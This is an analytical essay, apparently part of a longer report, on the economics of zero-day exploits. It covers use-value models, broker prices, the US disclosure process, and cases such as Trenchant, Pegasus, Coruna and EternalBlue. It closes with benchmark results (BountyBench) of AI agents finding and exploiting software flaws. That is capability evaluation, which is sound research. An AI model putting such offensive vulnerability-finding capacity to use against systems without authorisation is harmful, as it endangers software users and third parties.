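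Suppose the buyer has a 20% chance each year of exposing the flaw. The holder's persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and stealth from 0.5 to 0.4. The best threshold drops from 3 to 2, and the exploit's value to the holder drops from $6.98 million to $5.63 million. The holder should therefore sell a copy for anything above $1.35 million plus the cost of selling, even though the exploit is worth almost $7 million to the holder before the sale.

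If a holder refused to sell a copy of an exploit for 1 million, that would show only that the sale would have reduced the exploit's use value to the holder by at least 1 million minus the cost of selling. The holder can't lose more than the whole use value, so the use value must be at least this amount, but this is a very low minimum.

The lower threshold fits Smeets's point that buyers who suspect others hold the same exploit have less reason to be careful with it. He calls the result "use it or lose it" behaviour.

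### Why the price doesn't already include the value of waiting

The option to wait doesn't by itself explain why a kept exploit would be worth more than its price, because a buyer could also wait for high stakes. If the buyer and the holder had the same targets, skills and beliefs, the exploit would be worth 6.98 million to either, and the buyer might pay nearly that much.

Some of the gap exists because the holder knows how well the exploit works and whether they have already sold copies, while a buyer must take both partly on trust and so pays less.

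Much of the remaining gap between an exploit's worth and its price comes from competition between suppliers, because no buyer needs to pay much more than the cost of a replacement. People in the trade told DeSombre Bernsen that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. If an engineer costs 400,000 dollars a year, the labour costs 200,000 to 600,000 dollars. A competitive market would push the price towards that range plus a margin for failed projects, even if the exploit let a government prevent a war.

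The same delay is a reason to keep an exploit that its holder has no current use for. A holder who sells one and then needs another in a crisis may have to wait a year for it. DeSombre Bernsen warns that a government has no guarantee of finding a similar capability later.

Buyers' budgets also hold prices down. When Hacking Team wanted an exploit for a customer in Luxembourg, it briefly considered one that Netragard offered for $105,000. Tsyrklevich thinks the company chose one of Toropov's because it cost less than half as much and also worked on Apple computers. Hacking Team's spending limit reflected what its customers would pay for a whole spying product, so the price it paid was a poor guide to what Luxembourg's police or spies might have gained from the exploit.

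Each of these reasons means that a kept exploit's price underestimates its use value, which supports the floor argument's conclusion. The argument still fails when a holder has no real choice between selling and using the exploit.

### When a refusal to sell shows nothing

Keeping an exploit shows that its holder values it above a given price only if somebody offered that price. Netragard's catalogue included an exploit for Microsoft Paint that required the victim to choose "Save As", which Tsyrklevich calls a "useless bug". COSEINC, a Singaporean seller, offered Hacking Team two flaws that the software makers had already patched and a third for about 360,000 US dollars, a price he considers exorbitant. A ledger that gave every unsold exploit the price of a similar one that sold would put a price on all of these.

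Some holders of a good exploit cannot find a buyer. According to DeSombre Bernsen, a seller to the US government needs an existing contract to sell through or the name of the right official, and companies without recent government employees may find it extremely hard to locate buyers. For these holders, c may be as large as p, in which case the inequality implies only that the use value is not negative. The relevant price is also the one the holder could get. In the case that a former White House official described to her, this would be the 100,000 dollars the researcher received, not the 750,000 or more that the final customer paid.

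Others refuse to sell for reasons unrelated to use. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, turned down a customer because of its political commitments, and the customer's agent then asked Hacking Team for a substitute. DeSombre Bernsen found that some researchers stay in the business because they want their work "used for good". If such a researcher refuses 2 million dollars from a government they distrust, the refusal shows how strong their distrust is.

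Governments are the most important case, because a government that sold its exploits would give others a way to attack its own citizens. The CIA had no realistic way to sell the ten iPhone exploits it hadn't bought, so we can't infer their value from its failure to sell them. The four it bought are better evidence, because if it paid the market price for them, it presumably valued access to iPhones at least that highly. But that price may overstate the value of the other ten, since a spare exploit adds less than the first.

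A sale is imperfect evidence of how much the buyer values using an exploit. Hacking Team appears to have bought a Microsoft Office exploit that turned out to be fake. Brokers buy for resale, so what they pay depends on what they think customers will offer. A government could also pay millions for an exploit it never intends to use, to keep it from a rival. DeSombre Bernsen argues that China has shaped the East Asian market partly to keep such capabilities from the United States.

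The holder must also be able to use the exploit. DeSombre Bernsen notes that an operation often requires an implant and a system for controlling it remotely, as well as the exploit. Someone also has to choose targets and interpret the information collected. If the implant, control system and staff would cost the holder in the die example $3 million over the life of the exploit, the use value falls from $6.98 million to $3.98 million, and an offer of $5 million becomes attractive. For an amateur with no target, the use value may be zero however long they keep the exploit.

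The floor therefore applies only to holders who have a real offer, no objection to the buyer, and the means to use the exploit, which is a narrower group than the original argument suggests. A commercial spyware company comes close to this description because it could resell an exploit to a competitor or build it into its own product.

### When the stock of flaws changes

Axelrod and Iliev also used their model to predict that a growing market for zero-days would lead holders to use their exploits sooner. More searching leads to more independent discovery, so persistence falls and holders lower their thresholds. In their table of results, where stealth is always half of persistence, the best policy is worth 6.52 at a persistence of 0.9 and 4.52 at 0.5. At 0.1 it is worth 3.66, barely more than a single use, and the holder should use the exploit immediately whatever the stakes.

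They also expected prices to fall, because supply would grow and each exploit would be worth less. Advertised prices instead rose many times over in the following decade, probably because exploits became harder to replace. The model has no term for replacement cost, so it couldn't have predicted the rise.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software companies could use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, leaving fewer for government hacking tools to exploit. If he is right, each remaining exploit would have a lower persistence and so a lower use value, but would be harder to replace. Its price could rise towards the most that the keenest buyer would pay, even as that maximum fell. The price would then be closer to the use value, and so a better measure of it than it is now.

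The evidence for the model is limited. Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, which probably had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days at once, and conclude that its early use in a high-stakes situation fits the model's prediction. They suggest that China used its tools for industrial espionage, where the stakes were modest, because it expected the tools to stop working soon or expected careless targets not to notice. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand, and the model could fit almost any decision if all three can be adjusted. It is more useful for deciding when to use an exploit than for estimating an exploit's value from its past use.

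### Two halves of a chain

An exploit that gets into an app and one that escapes the app's sandbox may each be nearly useless alone. Economists call such goods complements because each is worth more to someone who has the other.

Suppose a buyer with neither exploit would pay 10,000 dollars for either one by itself, and a million for the pair. There are then several ways to value the holder's stock:

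- Adding the separate prices gives 20,000 dollars.
- Adding what the holder would lose if each exploit disappeared gives 1.98 million, since losing either one would cost 990,000.
- Valuing the pair as a unit gives 1 million.

Suppose two exploits are worth 10,000 dollars each alone but 1,000,000 dollars together. The correct value for the stock as a whole is 1,000,000 dollars. If an accountant has to divide that total, a standard rule for sharing a joint gain is the Shapley value, which averages what each exploit adds over every order in which the holder could have acquired them. Each exploit adds 10,000 dollars if it comes first and 990,000 if it comes second, so each gets 500,000.

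Someone who holds both halves of an exploit chain can have good reason to refuse a fair market price for one of them. An outsider who sees the holder turn down 10,000 dollars for a minor exploit can't tell that it completes a chain.

The Hacking Team archive shows that the company bought a PDF reader exploit for $80,500, apparently without the sandbox escape that Netragard could supply with it. Tsyrklevich found that the escape sold separately for around $90,000 to $120,000, which was more than the exploit cost. Netragard used modified versions of the escape in at least two chains, one starting in Flash and the other in the PDF reader. An escape that works with several entry exploits is worth more to a holder who has several, but a patch for it would break all of those chains at once.

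A cheap flaw can matter just as much if a larger exploit depends on it. Eugene Ching, the Singaporean researcher on contract to Hacking Team, needed one more flaw to make his Windows exploit work from inside Chrome. A local contact quoted him 20,000 Singapore dollars for one, about 15,000 US dollars. It is unclear whether he bought it or found his own. Without such a flaw, months of work that Hacking Team was paying for would have been useless against Chrome users.

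Market prices reflect some of this value. Companies that are missing a part go to brokers for it, DeSombre Bernsen reports, and if two of them want the same escape, they may bid its price well above what it would be worth alone. That is probably why the escape in Netragard's catalogue was so expensive. But not every exploit works with every other, so some parts may fit only one holder's chain. Without competing bids, the price of such a part stays low and can be far below its value to that holder.

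Complementarity also makes a spare's value depend on which other parts the holder has. If each of three parts has a 90% chance of surviving the year, and the risks are independent, the whole chain has only a 73% chance. With one compatible spare for each part, the chance that at least one complete chain survives rises to 97%. A second entry exploit can therefore add a lot for a holder whose whole chain depends on the first, though it adds nothing for one without an escape.

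### How the US government decides what to keep

The United States uses a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a vulnerability or tell the software's maker about it. The "equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* is the best account of how the process works.

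An agency that discovers a zero-day sends the secretariat a description of it and a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. The review board includes the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the Departments of State, Energy and Homeland Security. If its members can't agree, they vote. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. Otherwise, the board reviews the case every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are using a withheld flaw, members have one business day to decide again.

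The board has choices between full secrecy and full disclosure. It can restrict how agencies use the flaw, or warn only selected organisations.

The floor argument compares keeping an exploit with selling it, but here the alternative is to give the information away, which would make the country's own phones and networks safer. If the board keeps a flaw, it must therefore expect the value of using it to exceed the harm from leaving it open. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an adversary will find a certain flaw and do 200 million dollars of damage with it. The expected harm is 10 million dollars a year, so a board that keeps the flaw must think the access is worth at least that much. This floor is unrelated to the market price and could be far above or below it.

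In practice, the board doesn't have numbers like these, so the implied floor reflects its judgement of two quantities that nobody has measured. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for the risk. Even Microsoft struggles to estimate it, because other companies build Microsoft's code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

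Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year, 29 from new submissions and 10 from earlier cases that the board had reconsidered. Those ten show that a government can value the same flaw differently over time. Either the flaw's use value had fallen or the risk of leaving it open had risen, but the appendix doesn't give the reason.

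It also leaves out how many flaws the government kept. Officials have said they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that held for the 29 new submissions, the board kept at most three that year. If flaws last 6.9 years on average, as RAND found, keeping three a year would produce a stock of about 20. Jason Healey estimated that the NSA held dozens of exploitable flaws, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). He had expected hundreds, and had only "moderate confidence" in the lower figure.

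A stock of dozens is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the NSA's 2013 purchasing budget could buy 100 to 600 exploits a year. The NSA may have bought fewer, more expensive exploits. Another possible explanation is that the process exempts flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement, which a seller needs if it plans to supply other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that the government knows others may hold, where the case for disclosure is usually strongest. An agency may keep one of these flaws only because of its contract with the seller.

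A commentary in Lawfare points out that the government loses some access whenever it tells a maker about a flaw, so disclosure does net harm if nobody deploys a patch. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence couldn't report how many of the 39 disclosed flaws had patches because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, so the government doesn't know how much safety it got in return for the access it gave up.

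The balance between keeping and disclosing vulnerabilities can also change, because most of the process is policy, not law, and a president can change it. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the government reversing its current default, so that it would keep vulnerabilities unless there was a reason to disclose them. In September 2026 Healey and Daniel argued that AI will soon discover so many vulnerabilities that the government needs to change how it decides which ones to keep. Keeping them by default could multiply the government's stock without making any single exploit more valuable.

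### Why exploits make poor threats

Some kinds of power work without being used. A state with a strong army can get concessions because its neighbours can see the army. An exploit works only while the target doesn't know about it, so its holder can't display it.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the difficulty with a case from outside software. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly halted them. Japan, whose electronics and car industries depended on these materials, released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could cut off their supply again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a resource with high persistence and very low stealth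 too early, for stakes that were probably smaller than some it would face later.

The coercion did work once, because opening new mines takes years, but a software maker may need only days or weeks to produce a patch. A government might threaten to shut down a rival's power stations to win a concession. The rival may not believe the threat without proof, but a demonstration would give its engineers something to investigate. Naming the product would also let them disconnect it or search it for flaws, but a threat without that detail looks much like a bluff.

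An exploit can support coercion indirectly. Criminals who steal files and threaten to publish them don't need the exploit to keep working once they have the files. An implant already inside a power station may survive a patch for the flaw that let it in. In both cases the threat depends on what the holder obtained with the exploit, and the exploit's price is a poor measure of that.

A state can also have a reputation for always finding another way in. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by the attacks seen in quiet times, since an adversary may be saving its best resources for a crisis. A rival that takes this warning seriously may behave more cautiously even if the state never demonstrates an exploit. The rival fears the state's ability to keep producing exploits, which depends on researchers and suppliers and would survive the loss of any one stockpiled exploit.

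## Cases in which a price can be set beside the use or the damage

Axelrod and Iliev could calculate what an exploit was worth because they invented the stakes. Real holders don't publish what they gain. In a few cases, though, there is a price on record and also some evidence of what the exploit did or what its loss cost somebody. The second figure is usually far larger than the first, for some mixture of these reasons:

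- **Buyer's surplus.** The buyer gains more from the exploit than it paid.
- **A seller's weak position.** The seller knows few buyers, or is in a hurry, and accepts less than rival bidders would have paid.
- **Harm to third parties.** People who had no part in the sale suffer damage that no buyer pays for.

Suppose a researcher sells an exploit for 300,000 dollars to the only buyer she can find, but competition among buyers would have raised the price to 1 million. The buyer gets intelligence worth 5 million dollars from it, and criminals who later copy it do 50 million dollars of damage to strangers. Her weak bargaining position cost her 700,000 dollars. Even at the competitive price, the buyer would have had a surplus of 4 million dollars, which is the kind of gap the floor argument was about. Nobody may gain the 50 million, but anyone who can cause that much damage has leverage.

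### Eight tools from Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Azimuth, one of the two firms that merged to form it, unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone for the FBI. Peter Williams became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. By then he had been stealing its tools for two and a half years and, under the name John Taylor, selling them to the Russian broker Operation Zero.

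Prosecutors refer to the tools only as Items 1 to 8 and never identified the software they attack. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* and its follow-up, *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, give terms for three of the contracts.

| Tool | Date | Agreed price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | April 2022 | About $240,000 | Further payments once the buyer had confirmed that it worked, and for updates |
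| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | In line with a bounty that the buyer had advertised in September |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |

The contracts promised Williams more than 4 million dollars in total, which leaves roughly 250,000 dollars for each of the other five tools. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support at 10,000 dollars a month.

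He collected much less than 4 million. The press release *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2026) reports that he received 1.3 million. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) notes that the court papers mention only upfront payments "in excess of" that sum, so he may have received more.

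*Confirmed Historical Prices* divides the 1.3 million dollars by eight, gets about 162,000 dollars per exploit, and compares this with Operation Zero's public offer of 20 million to show that brokers pay less than they advertise. But 162,000 is under 1% of 20 million, far below the 30 to 70% that the comparison is meant to illustrate. The 20 million was the top of a range for phone exploits, while Williams sold components that may not have been for phones. He also signed his first contract more than a year before Operation Zero announced that range. The 1.3 million leaves out later instalments, some of which he lost because the FBI caught him. Court papers compare only one contract with an advertised price, and the two prices match.

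A seller who signs a contract at the advertised price may not receive the full amount. If Williams received about $1.3 million in total, including $300,000 for Item 8, then at most $1 million came from the $2 million contract, and at least half of that contract's price was still unpaid a year and a half after he signed. Such contracts made later payments depend on the code continuing to work, so the advertised price covered the code's survival and upkeep as well as the secret itself.

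### A loss of 35 million dollars

Williams told FBI agents that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million. The U.S. Department of Justice said in a release that he admitted causing his employer a loss of $35 million, but it did not tie that figure to particular tools. Nobody has published the calculation. Williams's lawyer complained that the government had supplied only a summary of the losses the day before sentencing, and the firm gave its evidence under seal.

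Prosecutors asked the court to make Williams repay the full 35 million. The court cancelled a sealed hearing on the losses, due in May 2026, and ordered him to pay 10 million on top of the 1.3 million he already owed, as Zero Day reported. The total of 11.3 million is less than a third of what prosecutors wanted. The court gave no public reasons for the new figure, so it may be a compromise between the parties and shouldn't count as a second measurement of the loss.

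Williams sold Item 1 for about 240,000 dollars. The price of Item 3 isn't public, but if all eight contracts came to about 4 million dollars, Items 1 and 3 together can't have accounted for more than 1.5 million dollars. His estimate of their worth is at least 23 times that.

A loss of 35 million dollars works out at 17.5 million per tool. DeSombre Bernsen's source thought a final customer might pay 750,000 to 1 million dollars for a good bug. At that price, Trenchant would have had to lose 18 to 23 sales of each tool, which is a lot for a company that sells only to the United States and close allies. But its customers may have paid far more, or paid every year. Trenchant also sold components inside larger products, so the theft of one component may have prevented the sale of a whole system.

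Whatever the true loss, much of the gap probably comes from Williams's position as a seller. Trenchant could offer a tool to several agencies that trusted it. Williams was an anonymous thief who couldn't approach those agencies, and prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market. He had spent nothing on development and had no use for the tools himself, so he could accept any price that made the risk seem worthwhile. (He earned over 2.25 million dollars from Trenchant in the same years, more than he is known to have made from the thefts.)

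The contracts and the estimated loss do not measure what anyone could do with the tools. Prosecutors said the tools could reach millions of devices worldwide. Williams's lawyer replied that his client had picked the products "least likely to create harm". Both claims concern potential damage and were made to influence the sentence, and no victim of the eight tools is publicly known.

Some of the buyer's surplus came from resale. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he went on to sell the Russians at least one more tool. In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026), the US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury hasn't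 named the user or the price.

The Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates on 24 February 2026, the day of Williams's sentencing. It was the first time the government had imposed sanctions under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. One of the associates, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. His involvement suggests how exploits could reach criminals, although the government didn't say that these eight had done so. The sanctions also make it riskier to sell to Operation Zero, and if it has to raise its offers to attract sellers, the increase will compensate them for the legal risk rather than pay for better exploits.

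### One exploit and many customers

A company that uses an exploit in a spying product can charge for it repeatedly. *Confirmed Historical Prices* gives NSO Group's 2016 rates for Pegasus, citing Engadget's account of a New York Times report. A customer paid $500,000 for installation and then bought the right to spy on a certain number of phones.

| Phones | Price | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|
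| First 10 iPhones or Android phones | $650,000 | $65,000 |
| 10 more | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| 20 more | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 50 more | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 more | $800,000 | $8,000 |

The smallest iPhone package therefore cost 1.15 million dollars. These rates became public in September 2016, the same month Zerodium raised its standing offer for an iPhone exploit chain to 1.5 million. The researcher who found the flaws was paid once, while two customers buying this package would have paid NSO more than Zerodium's offer, and ten would have paid it 11.5 million.

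Most of the fee may have paid for things other than the exploit. NSO also supplied the implant, servers, training and support, and it had to replace chains that Apple broke. Its prices for older phones give a rough idea of how much these other things added to the fee. NSO charged 300,000 dollars to target ten Symbian phones, 350,000 less than for ten iPhones, although the servers and training were presumably much the same. If the whole difference reflected the difficulty of getting into an iPhone, five customers would have covered the cost of a 1.5-million-dollar chain. If part of it reflected greater demand for access to iPhones, the exploit's share was smaller and it would have taken more customers to cover that cost.

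Hacking Team's accounts show a more direct charge for exploits. In early 2012 it billed a reseller for Egypt 58,000 euros, about 73,000 dollars, for access to its "Exploit Portal". The non-exclusive Flash exploits it later bought from Toropov cost about 40,000 dollars each, so the fee from one such customer could have covered the full price of an exploit.

Resellers add to the price without changing the exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists a Pegasus contract for Ghana in which NSO charged an intermediary $5.5 million and the intermediary charged the state $8 million. A power score for Ghana based on the second price would be 45% higher than one based on the first, though the state could reach the same phones.

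None of these prices reflect the harm that Pegasus did to its targets, and court awards barely do. In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation in its suit against NSO over attacks on about 1,400 WhatsApp users. The jury added $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $4 million. The compensation was for WhatsApp's own costs, so none of it went to a journalist whose sources were exposed or a dissident whose family was threatened.

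### The Coruna kit

One set of iPhone exploits had at least three users in a single year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits, which form five full chains against versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025, Google's researchers found a surveillance vendor's customer using parts of the kit on selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it on compromised Ukrainian websites to attack iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, Chinese criminals had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location.

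The criminals used the kit to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit 'Coruna' Found Powering Global Attacks* reported that iVerify, a phone security company that studied the kit independently, called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones. Wired's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit* put the number of infected phones at tens of thousands or more.

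It is not known whether money changed hands in any of the transfers, or how much. Google's researchers write that the route is unclear but suggests an active market for "second hand" exploits. Rocky Cole of iVerify estimated that the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop. Crowdfense offers $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a new chain that attacks an iPhone through its Safari browser, but multiplying that by five, to get $12.5 million to $17.5 million, would give the wrong value for Coruna at any date, because its chains mostly cover successive versions of iOS. On a fully updated phone, a holder would have had one working chain at a time, and none by 2025.

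Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before the first sighting. Help Net Security's *Coruna* notes that most of the vulnerabilities, and possibly all, already had fixes. The kit would therefore have been worth nothing on a broker's list of zero-day prices just before it infected more phones than ever. Suppose the number of unpatched phones declines exponentially with a mean of three months, as in the earlier example of value after a patch. About 0.05% of them would be left after 23 months. Apple has reported more than a billion iPhones in use, so about half a million would still be unpatched.

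At NSO's lowest rate of 8,000 dollars per phone, licences to spy on 20,000 phones would have cost 160 million dollars. Coruna wasn't necessarily worth that much to the criminals, because NSO's customers were paying to follow people they had chosen, for as long as they liked. A government that wants one minister's messages gains little from the phones of 20,000 strangers who visited a fake trading site. The criminals were willing to steal from anyone's wallet, so old exploits were good enough for them.

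### How firmly Coruna is tied to Trenchant

If the kit came from Williams's thefts, his contracts would show the missing price. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) collects the evidence for a link. Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Cole thought the code very likely came from US government tools. Google's researchers found that the comments in the code were in native English.

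Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna's code with the exploits from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign, disclosed by the company in June 2023, that hit dozens of its employees. Its researchers are confident that in both cases the same author wrote the exploits that take over the core of the phone's system. They also found that somebody kept updating the code after the disclosure, adding support for processors released late in 2023. This is good evidence that one capable team maintained the kit for years, but Kaspersky doesn't say who that team was.

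The evidence that Coruna leaked through Williams is weaker than the evidence that it came from Trenchant. Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals* (2026) treats his sale of American exploits to a Russian broker as certain, but Coruna's US origin as only possible. The dates fit, and suspected Russian spies used the kit. But no court document connects any of his eight items with it, and Trenchant's code could have leaked by another route. His $240,000 or $2 million therefore can't be reliably compared with the tens of thousands of infected phones, because what he sold may not be what infected them.

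### EternalBlue

The largest recorded damage from any leaked exploit followed a failed auction. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen hacking tools from the NSA. It published some of them as proof and put others up for auction. Bidders could not inspect the tools, losing bidders would not get their money back, and the group would decide when the auction ended. The group also offered to release everything publicly for a million bitcoin, then worth over 500 million dollars. By October, bids totaled less than two bitcoin, or about 1,000 dollars.

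The auctioned files did not contain EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files across a network, though people often compare that 1,000 dollars with the damage from it. The closest thing to a price for EternalBlue comes from January 2017, when the Shadow Brokers put a collection of Windows tools up for sale. They asked 250 bitcoin, about 225,000 dollars, for an exploit of this type and 750 bitcoin for the whole collection. No buyer is known to have paid, and the group gave the collection away in April.

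Microsoft had released a patch in March, so EternalBlue was already an n-day when attackers used it widely. In May, WannaCry, a program that copied itself between computers and locked their files, spread to more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Damage estimates range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. NotPetya followed in June. Andy Greenberg, the journalist who had compiled the Forbes price chart in 2012, later reported a White House estimate that NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage.

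The low bids in the failed auction are poor evidence of what the tools were worth, because they mostly show how weak the seller's position was. Rich buyers had reason to fear that the NSA was watching, or that the seller was a foreign intelligence service with its own plans, and they could lose their bids and get nothing. The seller also faced all the difficulties Miller had in selling a secret, and was unknown, with no friend to vouch for him.

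WannaCry's operators, whom the US government identified as North Korean, collected about 140,000 dollars in ransom. An attacker who wanted only ransom and could predict that result would have refused to pay 225,000 dollars for the exploit. Yet even the lowest estimates of the damage are more than a thousand times the ransom. Almost all of the difference is harm to third parties, such as cancelled hospital appointments and halted factories, from which the attackers earned nothing.

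NotPetya is harder to classify because its makers wanted to do damage. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and the main target was Ukraine. The disruption there had use value for the attacker, though no market price. Much of the loss fell on companies elsewhere, such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and some fell in Russia. A buyer might have paid for the damage in Ukraine, but would hardly have paid extra for the damage outside it.

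The full 10 billion also can't be attributed to EternalBlue. NotPetya first entered networks through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it also spread using a second leaked exploit and stolen passwords, which let it reach patched machines. Somebody else had to write the rest of the program. The damage also depended on how many organisations hadn't installed the March patch. The estimate is an upper limit on the damage a holder of EternalBlue could do, and only a holder who also had the other tools and access, and no concern for bystanders, could approach it.

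The NSA had handled EternalBlue more carefully. According to the Washington Post, it used the exploit for more than five years, and former officials praised the intelligence gained. When the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which was then able to issue a patch before the exploit was released. The information that could have prevented most of the harm was therefore also passed on for free.

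### Cheap ways into a network

Flaws in edge devices, such as routers and gateways, raise the same problem with ordinary broker prices. *Edge Under Siege*, the study by TrendAI (Trend Micro's business arm) that contains the survey of price lists, argues that these flaws are far too cheap for the access they give. Crowdfense offers up to 100,000 dollars for an exploit that takes control of a Cisco or Fortinet device, and 50,000 for a home router. It offers 50 to 70 times the Cisco price for an iPhone exploit chain.

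TrendAI points to campaigns in which attackers used one such exploit against hundreds of victims. At 200 victims, a 100,000-dollar exploit costs 500 dollars per organisation. A 7-million-dollar iPhone chain would have to work on 14,000 people to match that cost per victim. Edge devices also often give attackers a way into the rest of the network. In attacks on Ivanti's remote access product, which has about 33,000 installations, one group stole login details from the device and used them to take control of the victim's whole network.

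TrendAI also compares brokers' offers with prizes at its own Pwn2Own contest. It finds that Crowdfense offers about 20 to 40 times the prize for phones but only 2 to 5 times the prize for home routers, which it takes as confirmation that edge flaws are underpriced. However, the router prizes range from 3,000 to 25,000 dollars, so the offer is between 2 and nearly 17 times the prize. Contest prizes also depend on what the organiser and its sponsors want to attract, and phone makers' high bounties may give the organiser little reason to compete. The comparison therefore adds little to the evidence from the campaigns.

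A simpler explanation for the low prices is that edge flaws are probably easier to find, and so cheaper to replace, than a chain of phone exploits. If so, the gap is buyer's surplus, and competition among sellers keeps it large. TrendAI likewise calls these exploits "affordable enough to burn". A buyer that can cheaply replace an exploit has less reason to save it for a crisis, so it can attack hundreds of networks at once and accept that somebody will notice.

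These figures are offers. Crowdfense's list names Ivanti, F5 and several other makers of edge devices without giving prices, although Ivanti's products have been among the most frequently attacked. TrendAI buys flaws and sells protection against attacks, so it has reasons to want edge devices taken more seriously.

If a proxy measured power in money, an exploit for a Cisco device would add $100,000 to its holder's score and an iPhone exploit chain would add up to $7 million. That ratio might seem about right to a state that wants to read one minister's messages, but a state that wants to copy the files of two hundred companies would get more from the Cisco exploit. It could also buy seventy exploits at the Cisco price for the top price of one iPhone chain.

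## Scoring AI agents in dollars for the vulnerabilities they find

Researchers who test AI agents (language models with software that lets them run programs and see the results) face much the same problem as a state comparing one iPhone chain with seventy Cisco exploits. A simple count of the flaws an agent finds gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one, so some researchers count in dollars instead. They have mostly ignored brokers' prices. One group credits an agent with the bounty paid for the flaw, and another counts the money a thief could take with it. A third possible unit is replacement cost, the cost of producing an equivalent exploit again. AI companies have begun to publish some of the figures needed to estimate it.

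### The bounty paid for a flaw

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 flaws in 25 open-source programs, each of which had earned somebody a bounty. They turned every flaw into three tasks:

- Detect: find a flaw without any hint and write an exploit that proves it.
- Exploit: write an exploit for a flaw that the researchers describe.
- Patch: fix a flaw that the researchers describe.

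For Detect, an agent gets the bounty paid to the original finder, between $40 and $30,485. For Patch, it gets the smaller sum paid for the repair, between $10 and $7,621. It gets nothing for Exploit, because bounty programmes don't pay for that separately. Zhang and colleagues subtract the token cost of every attempt, including failed ones, from the bounties. The token cost is what the model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes.

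They gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. The table shows five of them, with the money for Detect only.

| Agent | Flaws found, of 40 | Bounties | Token cost | Net | Exploits written, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $3,597 | 19 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $2,330 | 13 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $1,165 | 23 |
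| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | $822 | 27 |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0 | $0 | $368 | −$368 | 15 |

Agents running the same model, o3-high, have both the highest and the lowest scores, so the score depends on the whole agent and not only on the model. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 wrote the most exploits, but its score doesn't count them. That is odd if the score is used to measure power, since brokers pay for working exploits and have little use for bug reports.

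The eight agents together earned $9,700 for detection and $69,508 for patches. These totals include payments to several agents for the same flaw, whereas a real programme pays only the first finder. Counting each bounty once reduces the totals to $5,825 for detection and $14,794 for patches.

When Zhang and colleagues told the agents what category of flaw to look for, the detection total rose to $18,705. They suggest that an agent without this hint could try the categories one by one, as there are fewer than 1,000. That would add little profit. With the right category, the best agent earned $6,630 and spent about $98 on tokens. Trying all 27 categories that occur in the benchmark would cost it about $2,630, leaving a profit of $4,000, only about $400 more than the $3,597 it made with no hint.

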